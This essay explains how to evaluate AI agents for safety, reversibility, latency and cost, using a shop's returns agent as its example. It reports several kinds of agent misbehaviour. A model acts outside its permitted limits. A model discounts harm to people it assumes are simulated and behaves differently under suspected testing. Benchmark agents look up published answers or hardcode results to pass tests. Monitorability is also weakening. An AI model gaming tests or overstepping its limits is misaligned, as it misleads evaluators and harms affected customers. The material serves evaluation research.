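An agent can also do harm by getting a permitted action wrong. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues list the rules an agent must follow. In their customer-service tasks from *τ*-bench, it must make no unauthorised changes, charge and refund the right amounts, verify the customer's identity, and resist attempts to get round the policy. An LLM judge reads each trajectory and records the violations. Low-, medium- and high-severity violations have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 respectively. If a task has several violations, its weight w is that of the worst one.

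Compliance = tasks without a violation ÷ all tasks

Harm severity score = 1 − average w over the tasks with a violation

Safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity score)

Higher is better for all three. The last formula subtracts the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity, which is a standard way to calculate risk.

Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or medium severity. These verdicts depend on the judge, a limitation Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that did nothing would score 1 for safety, so the score should be reported with a success rate.

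The harm severity score is easy to misread because it covers only the tasks with violations. Suppose an agent has 8 low-severity violations and 2 high-severity ones in 100 tasks. The average weight is (8 × 0.25 + 2 × 1.0)/10 = 0.40, so the score is 0.60. If the developer eliminates the 8 low-severity violations, the average weight rises to 1.0 and the score drops to 0, although the agent now does less harm. The safety score correctly rises, from 0.96 to 0.98.

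### Two agents with the same safety score

Multiplying frequency by severity can make very different agents look alike.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a violation | 10% | 2.5% |
| Severity weight of each | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Compliance | 0.90 | 0.975 |
| Harm severity score | 0.75 | 0 |
| Safety | 1 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.975 | 1 − 0.025 × 1.0 = 0.975 |
| Violations in 200 returns | 20 minor | 5 severe |

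The tie depends on the weights, which count one severe violation as four minor ones. If a minor violation costs the shop £2 of a clerk's time and a severe one costs £500, agent A costs £40 a day and agent B costs £2,500.

Better weights would fix part of the problem. An average is the right measure when losses are small and frequent, because over a month the shop pays roughly the average. It is the wrong measure when one event does damage that the shop can't recover from or that later successes don't make up for. If the agent gives a customer's address to someone the customer is hiding from, handling 199 returns correctly that day doesn't compensate the customer.

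Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. They treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. But their safety score is itself an average, and that agent would score 0.99 on it. The shop would do better to set a separate limit for each level of severity, such as minor violations in at most 2% of returns and no severe ones at all.

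A limit of zero is hard to verify by testing. Agent B would have about a 52% chance (0.975^26) of going through the study's 26 airline tasks once without a violation. If n independent runs produce no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 200 returns without a violation, that upper limit is 1.5%, or three severe violations a day.

Aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, and no practical number of trial returns could establish a similarly low error rate for the shop's agent. To prevent the worst errors, the shop has to rely on limits in the scaffold, such as a payment function that rejects any refund larger than the order. The tester can check directly that this limit holds, whatever the model outputs.

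### Whether anyone can undo the action

Severity also doesn't show whether staff can repair the damage. A £500 refund to the wrong business customer is severe, but the customer may send it back the next day. Disclosing someone's order history may cost the shop nothing, but it can't be undone. If all of agent B's violations were misdirected refunds and all of agent A's were disclosures, the shop might reasonably prefer B.

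Whether an agent's action can be undone depends on the setting. In Zheng and colleagues' examples, a coding agent that saves changes to a version-controlled project can restore the earlier version, whereas an agent that sends commands to an industrial chemical process can't undo them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses catastrophic harm from reversible and irreversible threats separately.

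A simple metric is the share of harmful actions that staff fully undo within a set time. The clock should start when the agent acts, because many actions are reversible only for a while. For example, a shop can stop a wrongly addressed parcel only until the courier collects it, and can restore a cancelled order only while the item is in stock. Suppose a test produces 40 harmful actions, of which 30 are reversible for at least an hour. If staff undo 18 of them in time, they have reversed 45% of the harmful actions, although 75% were reversible. Faster detection could let them undo up to 12 more. Staff can prevent the other 10 only by stopping the agent before it acts, so those actions most need staff approval.

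### What developers test before release

Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 covers harmful requests to coding and computer-use agents, prompt injection, and influence campaigns. In the influence test, the model runs a social media campaign over several simulated weeks, with obstacles such as account bans. To measure what the model could do if it didn't refuse, Anthropic used a variant with less safety training. At the highest of three difficulty levels, its median score was 29.5 out of 32 for a campaign to discourage voting and 28.5 for one to inflame social divisions. The fully trained versions refused to take part.

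Anthropic calls the result inconclusive. The scores are close to the maximum, so the test can't distinguish between very capable models, and Claude simulated the people the campaign tried to influence. A shop that tested its agent only against simulated fraudsters could make the same mistake.

The card also reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions inside Anthropic, the model acted outside its permitted limits to finish a user's task. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the next version's November card, which also has sections on impossible tasks, escapes from test environments and AISI's own testing. These cards give far more information than most customers can find about the agents they use, given that Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index.

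### Models that suspect a test

All these results apply to real work only if the agent behaves the same way there as it does in tests. Suppose the returns agent breaks a rule in 1% of the tasks it identifies as tests and in 5% of the others. If it identifies 80% of the test tasks as tests and never mistakes a real customer's task for one, the measured violation rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%, while the rate for real customers is 5%.

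cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's figures for this. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test influenced the model. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, it appeared to shape a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, in either size or direction.

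A model might be more careful because it thinks someone is watching, or less careful because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in AISI's own testing and found the second pattern. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people its actions would affect were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently went ahead in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

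They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since an agent may also mistake real work for a test. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the agent suspects a test. The shop can reduce the problem by testing with copies of real requests and comparing the results with those from invented ones. If the agent breaks more rules on the copies, the invented tests probably overstated how well it behaves, though the real requests may also be harder.

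Monitoring an agent after release, often with a second model that reads its actions and reasoning, is also becoming harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from pre-release tests that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. More monitoring therefore can't simply make up for less reliable tests, which is a further reason to put firm limits in the scaffold.

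### Testing by autonomy or by stakes

Safety testing is expensive, so a company or regulator has to decide which agents need the most. Rabanser and colleagues argue that requirements should rise with autonomy. When a person reviews an agent's output before it takes effect, the reviewer can catch mistakes, which helps explain why programmers adopted coding assistants that were far from reliable. When the output is the final action, every failure takes effect. Mitchell and colleagues worry that highly autonomous agents may override their controls, which is another reason to set stricter requirements for them.

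The other view is that requirements should depend on what the agent could damage. Zheng and colleagues would have a company assess a deployment's potential impact and reversibility before deciding how much autonomy to permit. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise links potential harm to an agent's access and to the stakes of the setting. A rule based on autonomy would impose few requirements on ExxonMobil's advisory system for field engineers, because the system only makes recommendations, but a bad recommendation can lead to the wrong equipment being permanently installed in a well. The same rule would impose the strictest tests on the unattended calculator agent, which can hardly harm anyone.

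Suppose an agent proposes 200 refunds a day and gets 2% of them wrong. If a clerk catches three of the four errors, one wrong refund is issued each day.

| | Clerk reviews every refund | No review |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle shop, £50 lost per error | £50 a day | £200 a day |
| Jeweller, £2,000 lost per error | £2,000 a day | £8,000 a day |

Removing the clerk multiplies the loss by four in both shops. But the jeweller's supervised agent still loses ten times as much as the kettle shop's unsupervised one, so a rule based only on autonomy would require stricter tests for the wrong agent. If the clerk approves everything without reading it, supervision has no benefit and the two columns are the same.

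The stakes seem a better basis than autonomy for deciding how much testing a deployment needs. Autonomy seems more useful for deciding whether to test the agent alone or together with its human reviewer. If a clerk reviews every refund an agent proposes, the tester should examine the two together, for instance by planting wrong refunds to see whether the clerk catches them. Without review, the agent has to meet the standard alone.

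A stakes-based rule is hard to apply mainly because the developer of a general-purpose agent doesn't know whether a shop will use it to refund kettles or diamonds. The developer knows the agent's tools and approval steps and can test them before release. But only the shop knows how much a wrong refund would cost, so the shop has to run the final test itself.

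## Latency and cost

A wrong refund affects the shop's budget as well as its safety tests. An agent that is cheap to run may be expensive to use if clerks have to fix many of its mistakes, and an accurate agent may be too slow for a customer waiting in a chat. The amounts below are in dollars because model providers usually price tokens that way.

### Why an agent's costs vary

A response generator calls the model once, so its cost is roughly the number of tokens times the price per token, and the length of the reply limits both the cost and the wait. For an agent, *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the costs of tools, memory and retries.

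Input tokens also grow faster than the number of calls, because the scaffold resends the whole history with each call. Suppose the returns agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and each step adds 1,000. Ten calls use 65,000 input tokens in total, and twenty use 230,000, about 3.5 times as many.

Providers reduce the cost of re-reading by caching, which means they store the results of processing earlier text and charge about a tenth of the normal price to reuse them. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, and found that re-reading earlier context was still the largest expense. It made up 59.5% of the cost, compared with 29.2% for new input and 11.2% for the model's output.

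The cache also expires if nobody uses it for a while. The cache supplied 97.5% of a step's input when the step followed a tool result, but only 84.4% when it followed a message from a person. An approval step can therefore make an agent more expensive as well as slower. If a clerk takes ten minutes to approve a refund, the shop may have to pay full price to process the whole history again.

Agents also use many tokens on tasks they never complete. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang et al., 2026) tested eight models on SWE-bench Verified and found that the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2, which suggests that some models are bad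 at stopping work on problems they can't solve.

Running agents in parallel saves time but not money. If three subagents each take 20 seconds to look up an order, running them in parallel takes 20 seconds instead of 60, but each subagent still needs its own copy of the instructions.

### Which delay to measure

Time to first output runs from the request to the first words the user sees. Time to completion runs from the request to the finished job, including tool calls and any wait for a person's approval.

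A customer asking a response generator about opened headphones mainly notices the delay before the first words, because they can start reading while the system writes the rest. A router should be fast because it adds its own delay before the reply can start. For the agent that refunds the kettle, both the time to first output and the total time matter, because it can write "Let me look into that" within a second and then take two minutes. A planning agent's user can do something else in the meantime and mostly cares when the return is arranged. For an agent that works overnight, the time to first output hardly matters, and a tester should measure the share of jobs it finishes by morning.

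Tokens per task and tool calls per task help explain these delays, but the number of calls can be misleading. In Zhu and colleagues' data, calls that took over a minute made up 4% of all tool calls but 85% of the time spent on tools. Removing one slow call to a courier's website would save more time than removing a dozen quick order searches.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, assign dollar values to delays and errors. They suggest that a hospital using a model to write medical notes might lose $1 per minute of delay and over $100 per error. For a shop's search engine, an error might cost only $1, but every extra tenth of a second drives customers away.

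### Cost per success and cost per task

Cost per success is total spending, including on failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks completed correctly. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) derives the same ratio for a single problem. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the first success on average takes 1/p attempts and costs c/p.

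This can rank two agents in the wrong order for a team that has to repair failures. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and repairing a failure costs r, the expected cost per task is c + (1 − p) × r.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Success rate | 80% | 50% |
| Cost per success | 0.40/0.80 = $0.50 | 0.10/0.50 = $0.20 |
| Cost per task if a repair costs $5 | 0.40 + 0.20 × 5 = $1.40 | 0.10 + 0.50 × 5 = $2.60 |

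B is cheaper per success, but A is cheaper per task if a repair costs more than $1. Like pass@k, cost per success suits work where failures are harmless and a test can identify the successful attempt. If B always fails on the same half of the returns, its cost per success for those returns is infinite.

Waiting time can reverse the order again. If A takes 90 seconds and B takes 20, B becomes the better choice when the extra 70 seconds cost the shop more than A's advantage of $1.20 per task, or about $1 per minute. Waiting might cost that much when someone is using a chat window, but not when the task runs overnight.

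Zellinger and Thomson used a formula of this kind to compare reasoning models with cheaper, faster ones on difficult mathematics questions. If waiting cost nothing, the reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than $0.01. If waiting cost $10 per minute, the threshold rose to $10. They conclude that companies automating meaningful work should usually choose the most powerful model, since errors are likely to cost far more than tokens. The study tested 2025 models on single answers. An agent's token bill can be much larger, but the same reasoning applies.

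The cost of an error is hard to estimate. Zellinger and Thomson put the cost of a wrong medical diagnosis at about $333 by multiplying the average malpractice payout by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit. This omits the harm to patients who never sue. The shop would make the same mistake if it counted only the wrong refunds that customers complained about.

### Adding the cost of human review

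The calculation so far assumes that somebody knows which returns failed. Suppose a clerk has to check every return to find out, at $1 each. A then costs $2.40 per task and B costs $3.60. A is still cheaper, but if a clerk could handle a return from the start for $3, B would cost more than using no agent. A repair costs more than $3 because the clerk also has to undo the mistake. Erol and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison and include the cost of a human expert among the options for each problem.

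*ACEM* (2026), a cost model for software agents, likewise adds human time to model costs as a separate term, because the ratio between the two varies widely. It treats the terms as independent, which seems wrong for choosing between agents, because a cheaper model may make more mistakes and so need more of the clerk's time.

Knowing better which returns to check can save more than cheaper tokens. If A's confidence scores put all its failures among 40% of the returns, the clerk could check only those, and the cost would fall from $2.40 to $1.80. Halving token prices would save only $0.20. Both figures assume that the clerk catches every failure, so the shop should use the detection rate it measured by planting wrong refunds.

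### The accuracy-cost frontier

A tester who doesn't know what an error costs can still use a chart of accuracy against cost to rule out some agents. The remaining agents form the accuracy-cost frontier, or Pareto frontier, where no alternative beats an agent on one measure without doing worse on the other.

The shop can also split its returns between agents. If it sends two thirds to A and one third to B, it pays an average of $0.30 per attempt and gets 70% right. An agent that costs $0.30 per attempt and gets 60% right is therefore below the frontier, even though A costs more and B is less accurate.

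*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) introduced the cost-accuracy frontier to agent evaluation. The paper argues that ranking agents by accuracy alone rewards spending, because an agent can often improve its score just by trying again. The accuracy of AlphaCode, an earlier programming system, rose from almost 0% to over 15% with 1,000 attempts per problem, and to over 30% with a million.

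The researchers tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems on which developers of several published agents had attributed leading scores to elaborate planning, debugging or reflection. They compared three of these agents with three simple strategies. The first called the same model up to five times, stopping when its code passed the example tests. The second did the same but gradually increased the randomness of the output. The third started with a cheap model and switched to a more expensive one after each failure.

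The strategy of increasing randomness was about as accurate as the best published agent. Two of those agents, Reflexion and LDB, cost over 50% more than it did, and the third, LATS, cost over 50 times more. The result shows that nobody had established where the agents' gains came from. It doesn't prove that planning and reflection are useless, because HumanEval is easy and its example tests make retries unusually effective.

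Kapoor and colleagues also distinguish the fixed cost of designing an agent from the variable cost of each run. On a question-answering benchmark, they searched for shorter prompts that kept the same accuracy, and cut the variable cost by 53% for GPT-3.5 and 41% for Llama-3-70B. The savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 tasks, which the returns desk would handle in about a week.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

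A year later, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) applied the idea on a much larger scale. The leaderboard, HAL, compares models, scaffolds and benchmarks together. The team ran nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average. Spreading them across hundreds of virtual machines cut the evaluation time from weeks to hours.

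Higher spending often brought little gain in accuracy. The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.1, was on the cost-accuracy frontier in only one benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose tokens cost less than a hundredth as much, was on it in seven of nine. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. A very cheap agent can be on the frontier despite low accuracy, so being on it isn't enough to recommend an agent.

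On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $171 to run and another cost $1,577, though their scores differed by only two percentage points. The paper attributes this to the scaffold, but the cheaper agent used GPT-5 and the other used Claude Sonnet 4, so some of the difference may come from the models.

In the paper's best-known finding, a model set to reason more was no more accurate than the same model set to reason less in 21 of 36 comparisons. According to the paper's abstract, more reasoning reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 comparisons include cases where accuracy stayed the same. The higher setting gave the Claude models only 4,096 tokens for reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about current models, which can reason for far longer.

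Models that used more tokens tended to be more accurate on six of the nine benchmarks. Bai and colleagues ran the same agent on the same problem four times and found that accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. The expensive runs contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. These findings are compatible because a model that habitually works more thoroughly may do better, while an unusually long run often means that the agent is stuck.

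The HAL team also had language models search the logs for particular kinds of behaviour and checked a sample of the results by hand. On three benchmarks, this covered 1,634 transcripts.

- **Shortcuts.** In eight cases, agents found a benchmark's published answers online. Others wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.
- **Costly mistakes.** Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card.
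- **Broken instructions.** In over 60% of failed tasks on two benchmarks, the final answer violated an explicit instruction.
- **Broken environments.** In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, so some of the failures may not have been its fault.
- **Checking.** Agents that verified their work were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, though easier tasks may also be easier to verify.

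The team also found leaked test examples when it inspected the logs, and it dropped an agent from its airline results because of them. It had already paid for those runs, which is a good reason to read a few logs before starting a large evaluation.

HAL doesn't report latency because its many parallel runs sometimes hit providers' usage limits, and the resulting waits would not reflect normal use. The shop should measure its agent's latency with the number of simultaneous requests it expects.

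Princeton University's *HAL* page now lists 26,597 runs, but the team has paused adding new models, so the rankings are mainly useful as a record of 2025. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* also accounts for cost, but measures how well one agent handles many different jobs.

### What agent runs cost in 2026

Zhu and colleagues' records from September 2025 to June 2026 show that the costs of real use are unequal. A request is one instruction from the user, and a session can contain many requests.

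| | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a request | $0.33 | $1.01 | $2.44 | $9.33 |
| Cost of a session | $0.61 | $9.70 | $13.40 | $178 |
| Time to complete a request | 38 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 6.4 minutes | 43.9 minutes |

A company that budgeted for every session at the median cost would spend about 16 times its budget. The developers were mostly the researchers and their colleagues. The costs are estimates at list prices, so a company with a subscription or a discount would pay a different amount.

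List prices are also a poor guide to which model is cheaper to use. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on nine sets of questions. In 21.8% of the comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to use. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78% lower than GPT-5.2's, but it cost 22% more overall because it produced far more reasoning tokens. In the paper's revised version, which adds agent tasks, the share is 32%.

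AI bills have surprised some companies. In *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It'd Cost Them*, Landymore (2026) cites reports that Uber's engineers used up the company's 2026 AI budget by April, and that one Nvidia team spent far more on computing than on its staff. These are extreme cases, and nobody can tell whether the money was wasted without knowing what the agents produced.

Agents predict their own costs poorly. When Bai and colleagues asked them to estimate their token use before starting a task, the correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, and every model's estimates were too low. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) suggests that the range of costs a task might have may be easier to predict. The shop can therefore plan for a range and set a spending cap for runs that exceed it.

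Suppose an agent handles 95 of 100 returns for $0.30 each, but gets stuck on the other five and spends $12 on each. The average is $0.89. A cap of $2 per return reduces the average to $0.39. Even if one of the five would eventually have succeeded without the cap, the shop saves $50 in tokens and pays $5 for one more repair.

### Whether cost scores go out of date

Prices change so quickly that a cost score may be wrong within months. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens in 2023, while GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 and $14 in early 2026. The price of o3 fell by 80% after its release. Providers can also charge different amounts for the same model.

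Kapoor and colleagues accepted much of this objection in their 2024 paper. They consider dollar cost a poor measure for researchers comparing designs, because a result shouldn't change when a provider cuts its prices. But a company choosing an agent has to pay the current price, so its score should change when prices do. They recommend publishing input and output token counts alongside the dollar cost so that anyone can recalculate it. HAL accordingly dates its prices to 24 September 2025.

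With caching, total input and output token counts are not enough to work out what a run costs. For example, a run that re-reads 600,000 tokens from the cache, adds 20,000 new ones and writes 3,000 costs $0.30 + $0.125 + $0.075 = $0.50 at the prices Zhu and colleagues list for Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8. Without caching, the same run would cost about $3.18. The input total is 620,000 tokens in both cases, so testers should report cached and new input separately.

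Token counts are an incomplete measure of cost. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) points out that hidden reasoning and adjustable effort make prices per token hard to compare between providers. Rankings by tokens and by dollars can also differ. On HAL, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of eight benchmarks but on the dollar frontier in only one.

Falling token prices also don't reduce the cost of mistakes. If tokens became free, agent A would still cost the shop $1.00 per return in repairs, and agent B would cost $2.50. A's advantage would grow from $1.20 to $1.50 per return, so accuracy would matter more to the shop's choice.
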